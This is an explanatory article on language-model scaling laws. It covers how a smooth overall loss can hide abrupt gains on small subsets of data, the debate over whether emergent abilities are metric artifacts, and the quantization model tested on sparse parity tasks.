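# Smooth Overall Loss and Sudden Gains on Part of the Data: Capacity Allocation in Language Models

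## How an average loss can hide a sudden change in one part of the data

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers follow its progress mainly through the validation loss, which averages the model's errors over a large collection of text held out from training. As models grow, this average falls gradually, and researchers can forecast it fairly well. But the collection may include news, computer code, recipes and biographies, and the loss on one of these can stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then drop within a narrow one, even as the average falls smoothly. This is possible partly because a small share of the text has little effect on the average. It may also depend on the model's capacity, which is the amount of information or number of features it can hold after training, and on how training divides that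 capacity among the kinds of text.

### Tokens, loss and scale

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The loss is 6 nats when the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, 1 nat when that probability is about 0.37, and 0 when it is 1. The validation loss is the mean of these losses over the held-out text.

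Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, over many steps, each using a batch of text. "Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of training steps. Researchers often combine these into compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law in each quantity when the other quantities are not limiting it. For parameters, their fit is L = (c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode tokens and positions) and c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, at any starting size, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters under this formula. Later formulas add a floor below which the loss cannot fall.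 The best-known one, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), has three terms, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains as the entropy of the text itself, an error due to limited parameters and an error due to limited training. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as still unclear.

Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show the particular technologies behind it.

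### The overall loss as a weighted average

Suppose someone sorts the held-out text into subsets, also called sub-distributions, by domain, task, fact or type of token. Each subset i has its own average loss Lᵢ and contains a share wᵢ of all the tokens. The overall loss is then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ, where the shares add up to 1.

This is an identity, so it holds for every model. The loss curve describes the model alone only if each part's share of the data stays fixed. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed account of one training run on 400 billion tokens, fitted a power law to the training loss with an R² of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fit was imperfect largely because the mix of data varied from batch to batch. The R² was 0.93 for the loss on a fixed held-out mixture.

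A smooth L places very little restriction on the separate Lᵢ. For any smooth curve L and any curve L₁, however jagged, the identity holds if the loss on the remaining text is (L − w₁L₁)/(1 − w₁). When w₁ is small, a slight change in that remaining loss is enough to offset a sudden drop in L₁.

Suppose a subset makes up 0.1% of the tokens and its loss falls from 6 nats to 1. The typical probability of the right token in that subset rises about 150-fold, but the overall loss falls by only 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 nats. If the overall loss was 3 nats, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies that 2.2% more parameters would have lowered it by the same amount. They also found that the loss varies by a few percent when a network's depth and width change at a fixed parameter count. A 3% variation would be 0.09 nats, eighteen times the effect of the subset's improvement. The next table repeats the calculation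 for other shares of the tokens.

| Subset's share of tokens | Fall in overall loss when the subset goes from 6 nats to 1 | Extra parameters that would bring the same fall, starting from 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 11 times as many |
| 1% | 0.05 | 25% more |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 2.2% more |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.2% more |

An abrupt change in a tenth of the data would be hard to miss in the average loss. If the subset is around 1% of the data, the change begins to look like an ordinary deviation from the fitted line, and if it is smaller, nobody would notice the change without looking at the subset separately.

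If we also assume that no subset gets worse as the model grows, then w₁ times the fall in L₁ cannot exceed the fall in L. When L is 3 nats, doubling the parameters lowers it by about 0.15 nats, so a subset with half of the tokens can improve by at most 0.31 nats. For a subset with 0.1% of the tokens, the limit is about 150 nats, which has no practical effect because even blind guessing gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The assumption can also fail, since subsets can get worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a benchmark with easy and hard questions. If the score on the easy ones declines while the score on the hard ones improves, the total looks flat and may then seem to rise suddenly.

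A jump in one subset can be hidden in the overall loss because the subset is a small share of the data, or because many subsets jump at different model sizes. If a thousand subsets each hold 0.1% of the tokens, and the loss on each falls from 6 nats to 1 at its own model size, the overall loss also falls from 6 to 1, but in a thousand steps of 0.005 that look like a gradual curve when plotted. The curve's shape depends only on how the thousand thresholds are spaced. If the loss drops on the same number of subsets with each doubling of model size, the overall loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of size. If that number shrinks at a suitable rate with each doubling, the overall loss follows a power law.

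Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that real scaling laws arise from discrete skills that models acquire one by one, starting with those needed most often in the data. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses a related model to derive how much the total loss changes when a network masters the k-th most common skill. If the frequency of skills falls off as k^−(α+1), the relative change is roughly α/k, so each new skill changes the total loss by a smaller fraction than the one before.

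*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a smooth loss can be the average of separate drops on individual tokens. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese, English, mathematics and code, and recorded the loss on individual held-out tokens throughout. The loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a limited stretch of training and then stayed on a lower plateau. Different tokens dropped at different times. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, and the average of these curves closely matched the smooth validation loss.

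However, single tokens are much smaller units than domains or tasks, and averaging smooths the loss on a subset just as it smooths the overall loss. If the loss on each token in a legal corpus drops suddenly, but the drops are spread over a wide range of scale, the loss on legal text declines gradually. The loss on a whole subset falls abruptly only if much of it falls at about the same scale, and sudden drops on single tokens do not explain why that should happen.

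### The 2022 claim of emergent abilities

At first, the debate about sudden gains focused on task scores and paid little attention to the loss on subsets of the data. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They described scores that stay near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and are well above chance afterwards. They stressed that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

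Their survey gathered dozens of cases. On short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

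Wei and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss on six of the tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores had not changed. The task scores therefore do not establish that the loss on any subset jumped. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the later literature, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but changes continuously under a finer one. Measured by loss, a subset has had no abrupt gain if the loss on its right answers declines gradually, even if its score jumps.

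### What "smooth" and "abrupt" can mean

Companies usually train only a few sizes of a model family, and each point on a graph of emergent abilities is a separate model. PaLM's improvement on Word in Context came somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. With no model in between, a sudden rise at 300 billion and a steady climb over the whole interval would produce the same two points. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, only DeepMind's largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, scored above chance, so the evidence for a jump comes from one model. Claims of smoothness have the same problem, because a line through five widely spaced points can hide considerable irregularity between them.

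No finite set of models can show a true discontinuity. Zhao's definition allows for this by letting the curve for every finite system be smooth and placing the sharp change in the limit that these curves approach. For experiments, it is more useful to call a gain abrupt when most of the improvement on a subset falls within a small part of the range of scale studied. Whether a gain counts as abrupt then depends on the range and the axis.

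Model sizes usually grow by multiplication, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post from December 2023, describes emergence as a shape on such an axis. A logarithmic axis compresses the large sizes, which can make steady growth look abrupt. Suppose a score rises in strict proportion to parameters, from 0.1 billion to 100 billion. On an ordinary axis it is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis about 90% of the gain falls in the last third of the graph, and the curve looks flat and then steep. Both graphs are accurate, so "abrupt" has to mean either abrupt per doubling or abrupt per added parameter, and a gain can be abrupt by one measure but not the other.

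The threshold can also depend on which quantity is used to measure scale. Wei and colleagues plotted mostly against compute, which rises with parameters in most model families, and many families train every size on the same number of examples. But these quantities don't always rise together. In their list, Gopher rises above chance on about half the topics of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 280 billion parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla does so on a similar number of topics at 70 billion. Both models took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, so the two thresholds are about the same in compute but differ by a factor of four in parameters.

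A graph across model sizes compares finished models that each began from a different random starting point, and a jump between two of them means that their training ended in different places. A graph over training steps follows a single network, usually with far more measurements, and a jump there shows when that network learned something. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found a jump of the second kind in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Early in training, models rapidly formed components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The change produced a visible bump in the training loss. It occurred in models of every size they examined with more than one layer, so comparing finished multilayer models would have shown no threshold in size.

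### Candidate explanations for a jump

When a score or a subset's loss does change suddenly between two model sizes, at least five explanations are available.

- The jump may be a metric artifact, in which a scoring rule such as exact match turns a gradual rise in probabilities into a leap, an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still sets beside the original claim.
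- The skill may be indivisible, so that a model gains nothing until it has the whole mechanism; *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve below a minimum number of layers.
- Capacity allocation may be responsible, if a small model lowers its overall loss more by spending its limited capacity on other text.
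- Chance may decide the outcome, because the seed, the number that fixes a run's random starting point and the order of its data, can make the difference between success and failure in models of the same size.
- The smaller model may have had too little training, which is a live possibility because larger models learn more from each token and because, as Kaplan and colleagues calculated, the most economical use of compute stops with the loss still about 10% above its final level.

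Several of these effects can occur in the same experiment. For example, a rare skill might work only once its mechanism is complete, compete with other text for capacity, and appear in only some seeds, even before it is scored by exact match.

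## Exact-match arithmetic: when the metric makes the jump

Some of the best-known sudden gains are in arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested models of different sizes on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with a few solved examples in each prompt. An answer earned credit only if all of it was right. The paper reported a significant jump between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. The largest model got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions. It scored 25.5% on four-digit addition, 9.3% on five-digit addition and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication, according to a table in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

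Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this all-or-nothing scoring could produce the jump by itself. On their account, an ability can look sudden and unpredictable while the error rate per token falls smoothly and predictably, because the metric distorts that error rate and small test sets make weak models look completely incapable.

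### Ten tokens, all of them right

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model produces each correct token with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens expected out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
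| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.47 nats per token, but exact match rises only slightly. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the loss by less than half as much, yet exact match rises by 80 percentage points. If the tokens are single digits, a model that guesses uniformly among the ten digits starts with a loss of 2.3 nats per digit. By the time exact match reaches 10%, the loss has fallen to 0.23 nats, 90% of the way to zero.

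To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for illustration that the loss per token follows the same kind of power law as the overall loss, (c/N)^a. Exact match on an answer of k tokens is then exp(−k(c/N)^a). Making the answer k times longer has the same effect as multiplying c by k^(1/a), so on a logarithmic axis of model size, the curve for a k-token answer is the single-token curve shifted towards larger models. If the loss halves with every fourfold increase in parameters, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to reach the same score on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor, k^(1/a), for answers with k fields that must all be correct.

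The shift explains why small models can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes, but it does not make the rise any steeper per doubling of parameters. For an answer of any length, going from 10% to 90% exact match requires the loss on the answer to fall about 22-fold, which takes roughly 480 times as many parameters at the rate just assumed. A leap between two neighbouring models therefore needs an additional cause, such as a wide gap between their sizes or a loss on arithmetic that falls much faster than the overall loss. Schaeffer and colleagues listed sparse sampling of large models, which leaves such gaps, among the causes of apparent emergence.

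They also acknowledged that p is not actually the same for every token. GPT-3 scored 80% on three-digit addition, which implies p of about 0.95 per digit if the answer has four digits. With five digits in the answer, the same p would give 76% on four-digit addition, but the model scored 25.5%. So the model was less accurate per digit on longer sums, which also have more digits to get right.

### The same GPT-3 outputs under another score

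For their main experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, which had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The models did two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits followed the familiar pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as the models got larger.

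The researchers then rescored the same outputs using token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an output into the right answer. This measure gives partial credit. For an answer of k tokens it is roughly k(1 − p), so it changes in proportion to the error rate. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size on both tasks. As the simple formula predicts, exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance grew roughly linearly.

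Both curves were computed from the same outputs, so their different shapes can only come from the metric. The evidence that the models themselves improved smoothly is weaker, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and no metric can show what happened between those sizes.

Partial credit also averages over digits that may be easy or hard for different reasons. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) tested two of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 592 × 392 = 232,064. Both confidently gave the correct first digit, but only about 20% of their samples had the correct last digit, which can be found from 2 × 2 alone. According to the paper, the first digit is unlikely to have come from a learned multiplication procedure. A score with partial credit could therefore rise as models learn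 roughly how large an answer should be, well before they can multiply.

Suppose nine tokens of an answer already have probability 0.99, and the tenth goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between two model sizes. Exact match rises from 9% to 82%, and the average loss per token falls by 0.22 nats. If all ten tokens instead rise together from 0.79 to 0.98, exact match and average loss change by the same amounts. Both measures can therefore be the same for a smooth change across the answer and a sudden change on one token, so telling them apart requires the loss on each token.

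### Success rates too low to register

A small test set can also produce a flat stretch, because a test of n questions cannot register a success rate much below 1/n. In the table above, a model with p = 0.5 answers one question in a thousand correctly. It has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and a 37% chance on 1,000. It needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. A researcher who records zero for several small models will conclude that they lack the ability.

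Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model they tested, including the smallest, scored above chance. They plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes an improvement from one in a million to one in a thousand visible. With more test questions, researchers can tell whether small models are improving while their scores look flat. The curve still bends on a linear axis, because a score of 0.1% looks like zero.

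*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) addresses the same difficulty with a method called PassUntil. The method samples a model's attempts at a task until a fixed number succeed, usually one or two, and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. It is designed for tasks where random guessing essentially never works, so it does not suit multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time.

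### Sudden gains across BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-bench, a public benchmark with more than 200 tasks. They used a measure that the benchmark's creators had proposed and named breakthroughness. It takes the difference between the best and worst scores in a model family and divides it by the root of the median squared step between neighbouring sizes:

B = ±(highest score − lowest score) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

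Here yᵢ is the score of the i-th model in order of size, and the sign is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 give B = 49, because the typical step is 1. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give B = 4. Another measure, linearity, replaces the median with the mean, so one huge step lowers the result. It gives 2.1 for the first series and 4 for the second. Neither measure accounts for how far apart the model sizes are, so a steady rise can look like a breakthrough if the largest model is far bigger than the rest.

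Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five showed possible emergence by this measure. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The metric explanation predicts this concentration, although a metric that many tasks use also has more chances to show a jump.

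Some curves may also look like breakthroughs by chance, especially when each has only a few points, because there are so many to compare. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families could give some 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the figure at around a million.

The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available, so the researchers rescored them with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grade. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct result, so lower is better. With this metric, the apparent jumps disappeared on the tasks they tested.

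### Making jumps in vision models

If a metric can create emergence, researchers should be able to produce emergence on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image tasks, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by counting only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the score stayed low and then rose sharply as the networks grew.

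They obtained the same effect by requiring several correct answers at once. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, improved steadily at classifying single handwritten characters, but the ability looked emergent when the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole sequence correctly. Networks that read handwritten digits behaved similarly, most clearly when the graph included only a few model sizes.

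These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but they cannot show how many published jumps arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues stated that their paper does not rule out real emergent abilities in language models.

### Smooth loss on the task is an assumption

The metric argument assumes that loss on the answer tokens falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues cited scaling laws to support this, but those mostly describe overall loss, which barely constrains the loss on a very small subset of the data, and arithmetic answers may be such a subset. Their re-scored outputs are direct evidence of gradual improvement, but only on two arithmetic tasks in one model family. Other subsets need their own measurements. Some jumps persist in continuous loss, as with synthetic biographies mixed into web text or one model trained from many random seeds.

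*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* states that a score with a threshold can jump from 0 to 1 even if the quantity underneath it moves only in small steps, whereas a continuous score changes only slightly when those steps are small enough. A jump in accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the model itself changed abruptly, since either small steps or a real jump in the probabilities can carry the score across its threshold.

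Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some sudden changes could be real. They discussed a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that scaling curves consist of several power laws joined at breaks. They thought these breaks could explain some reported abilities and the choice of metric could explain others.

### Multiple choice: the wrong options matter too

On a multiple-choice question, the loss on the right answer does not determine the score, even if that loss changes smoothly. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.6. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

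Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much the metric matters, using five model families and a dozen standard benchmarks. They tracked each question through three steps of scoring. First, the model assigns the right answer a probability among all the text it could write next. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Finally, accuracy records only whether the right option had the highest probability.

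At each stage, they calculated how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. After they rescaled the probabilities to the listed options, it was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions, and converting the scores to accuracy weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Using the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

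The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, because a better model puts more probability on plausible continuations in general. Suppose the right option's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1 across three model sizes, while the most likely wrong option's goes from 0.002 to 0.02 to 0.05. The loss on the right option falls by 2.3 nats each time. Accuracy is 0, 0 and then 1, because only the largest model gives the right option the higher probability.

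In this example, the loss on the right answer shows how well the model predicts that text, while the difference between right and wrong options shows whether the model can tell them apart. That difference may start to improve much later than the loss. Averaging accuracy over many questions does not necessarily smooth the result, because shifts among wrong options do not cancel out as random errors would in a simple mean.

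### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss falls below 2.2

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct empirical reply to the metric critique. It proposes comparing models by their pretraining loss, the loss on the large general corpus used for training, more than by their size. Size alone can mislead. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, was trained on more tokens than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and outscored it on the exam benchmark MMLU.

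They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with four English tokens for every Chinese one. The main three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a saved copy of each on 12 benchmarks. The other 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same benchmark scores, regardless of size or amount of training.

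On eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three main models did no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

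Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The bend near 2.2 remained. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that always gives four options 25% each scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore counted only improvement below 0.75, and none appeared before the threshold.

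They raised the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, the chance level for the four tasks shown would be between 0.16 and 0.25, and only the largest LaMDA model would have beaten it.

On MMLU, the probability of the correct option is a continuous metric that largely escapes this critique. Near 25%, it rises by about 1.9 percentage points when the correct option's log-probability advantage over the others grows by 0.1 nats, so a steadily growing average preference for the right answer would have moved the curve above 25% early. Too few questions can't explain the flat stretch either, because with 14,042 questions the sampling error of a 25% accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points.

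The case is much weaker for GSM8K. Du and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, then scored only the final answer by exact match. They did not report a continuous metric. A small chance of error at each step could keep the score near zero even as the model got better at each step. GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce one or two correct answers.

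Even on MMLU, performance starts improving late and then climbs gradually, so most of the improvement need not fall within a narrow range of scale. The threshold is also defined by overall pretraining loss, and the experiment did not track the loss on exam-like text in the corpus. Du and colleagues noted that the loss differs between documents and that a loss of 2.2 has no fixed meaning across models with different tokenizers or training text. The evidence for the threshold comes from their own models. The largest model in Pythia, a public family that they used to check their other results, never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released the intermediate LLaMA checkpoints needed to test the threshold.

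Later work suggests another reason for a flat average. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that performance on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions, as Zhao describes, and that the total rose only once the easy questions began to improve steadily. A continuous metric averaged over all questions could still hide these opposing trends. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures of language, including word length and vocabulary. These measures avoid the problem of pass-or-fail scoring, but they do not show that the loss on a particular subset fell suddenly.

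Zhao recommends further checks after a change of metric, including varying the prompts and removing their solved examples. Du and colleagues used solved examples in every MMLU and C-Eval prompt, so the improvement that began at a loss of 2.2 could have been in knowledge of the subjects or in the ability to use the examples. They favoured an explanation based on difficulty, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, had improved from the start. However, RACE supplies the needed information in a passage, while MMLU requires a model to recall it, so the tests differ in the source of the knowledge as well as in difficulty.

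## Sparse parity tasks: a smooth curve built from abrupt steps

Benchmarks such as MMLU mix many skills, and nobody knows exactly which skills a question requires or how often the training text requires them. Researchers can set both in an artificial dataset. Michaud and colleagues built one to test their quantization model, in which a smooth fall in overall loss is the sum of many abrupt gains on small parts of the data.

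### Quanta and how often they are useful

Predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", for example, a model has to do arithmetic, because memorizing every possible sum would be very inefficient. Michaud and colleagues call each such piece a quantum (plural quanta), an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. The name refers to Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks, and is unrelated to "quantization", which means storing a network's numbers at lower precision.

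The model rests on three hypotheses:

- A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
- Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
- The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law.

If k is a quantum's place in the list, the last hypothesis means that a randomly chosen prediction needs it with probability

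p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z,

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum is useful about 4% as often as the first, and the hundredth about 0.16% as often.

To get from these frequencies to a loss curve, Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. The loss on the predictions that need it is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the overall loss

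L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

The last bracket is the share of predictions that need something the network hasn't learned. Replacing that sum with an integral gives n^−α/(αZ), so

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (αZ).

The loss above the floor a, called the reducible loss, therefore falls as n^−α. This result does not depend much on a and b being the same for every quantum. When Michaud and colleagues assumed a higher starting loss for rarer quanta, the curve was still a power law apart from a small logarithmic correction.

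The fraction α/k mentioned earlier, by which each new skill lowers the reducible loss, follows from the same sum. Learning quantum k removes an amount proportional to k^−(α+1) from a reducible loss proportional to k^−α/α. At k = 100 and α = 0.4, the step is only 0.4% of the remaining reducible loss. The next hundred steps together lower the reducible loss by 24%.

Whether a task improves abruptly depends on where its quanta are in the list. If it needs only quanta 100 to 110, the model goes from failing to succeeding at it while n grows by about 10%. If it needs quanta 10, 100 and 1,000, its improvement is spread over a hundredfold range of n. One possible reason the loss on a subset might fall all at once is that the subset depends on a single quantum, or on several with similar frequencies.

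### Exponents for parameters and data

If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold about n = N/C quanta. Substituting this into n^−α gives a reducible loss proportional to N^−α. This derivation assumes that a network with limited capacity uses it for the most frequent quanta.

To see how loss scales with data, suppose a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of quantum k, so the rarest quantum the network can learn, quantum n, satisfies D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.29 for data and 0.4 for parameters. To learn twice as many quanta, a network needs twice the parameters but 2.6 times the data, because the remaining quanta are rarer.

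The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to training that repeats a limited amount of text, where parameters and unique text jointly limit the number of quanta. Repeating the text does not help with the rarest quanta, because it adds no new skills to the text.

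These formulas treat parameters and data as separate bottlenecks. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ, since larger ones also learn more from the same data. They compared the predicted relation between the two exponents with published measurements and found the measurements too messy to support or contradict it.

### Five hundred parity tasks

The parity of a set of bits is 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. In a sparse parity task, the input is a long string of random bits and the answer is the parity of a few fixed positions. If a task uses positions 4, 31 and 77, and these hold 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The other positions are irrelevant, and the network has to learn from examples which positions matter.

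Michaud and colleagues combined 500 such tasks in one dataset. Each input had 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit was on, identifying the task. Each task had its own randomly chosen set of three positions among the 100 task bits, out of 161,700 possible sets. The researchers drew the tasks with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4).

Knowing only some of the relevant bits in a parity task doesn't help a network predict the answer. A network that looks at two of the three correct bits still has a 50% chance of being right, so its loss is 0.69 nats, the same as for guessing. If every task is either unlearned or completely solved, the overall loss is 0.69 nats times the share of examples from unlearned tasks. The next table shows how much individual tasks contribute.

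| Task's rank by frequency | Share of examples | Examples in a batch of 20,000 | Fall in overall loss when the network learns it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6,900 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 275 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.055% | 11 | 0.0004 |
| 500 | 0.006% | 1 | 0.00004 |

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 fresh examples. To isolate the effect of data, the researchers took a network wide enough that its size would not matter and trained it repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. They recorded the lowest loss in each run.

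The overall loss roughly followed a power law in network width, training steps and amount of data. But the loss on each individual task stayed on a plateau during training and then dropped, at different times for different tasks. Each task also had a rough network size and a rough amount of data below which it remained unlearned and above which the network solved it. Networks learned the tasks approximately in order of frequency.

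Results were noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting point somewhat influences which tasks it learns. All their data experiments used the same seed and network size, so that influence could not vary between runs.

The measured exponents also differed from the predictions. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45. The time to learn a task grew as p^−0.81 rather than p^−1, so rare tasks took less time than expected, but that alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The finite number of tasks may explain part of the remaining difference. With only 500 tasks, the hundredth most common task accounts for 0.8% of the remaining loss, twice its share in an endless list, and the curve has to steepen as the tasks run out.

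The parameter exponent was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that width affects both how much a network can hold and how well it trains. The data exponent was higher than predicted for small α, possibly because they recorded the loss at its minimum, before the network had learned some of the rarer tasks. When they also counted tasks learned after that point, the number of tasks learned grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted. So the experiment supports the general mechanism better than the exact formulas.

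Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging over tasks smooths the loss curve. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of two bits each, with unequal frequencies. The fall in the overall loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and the time of learning.

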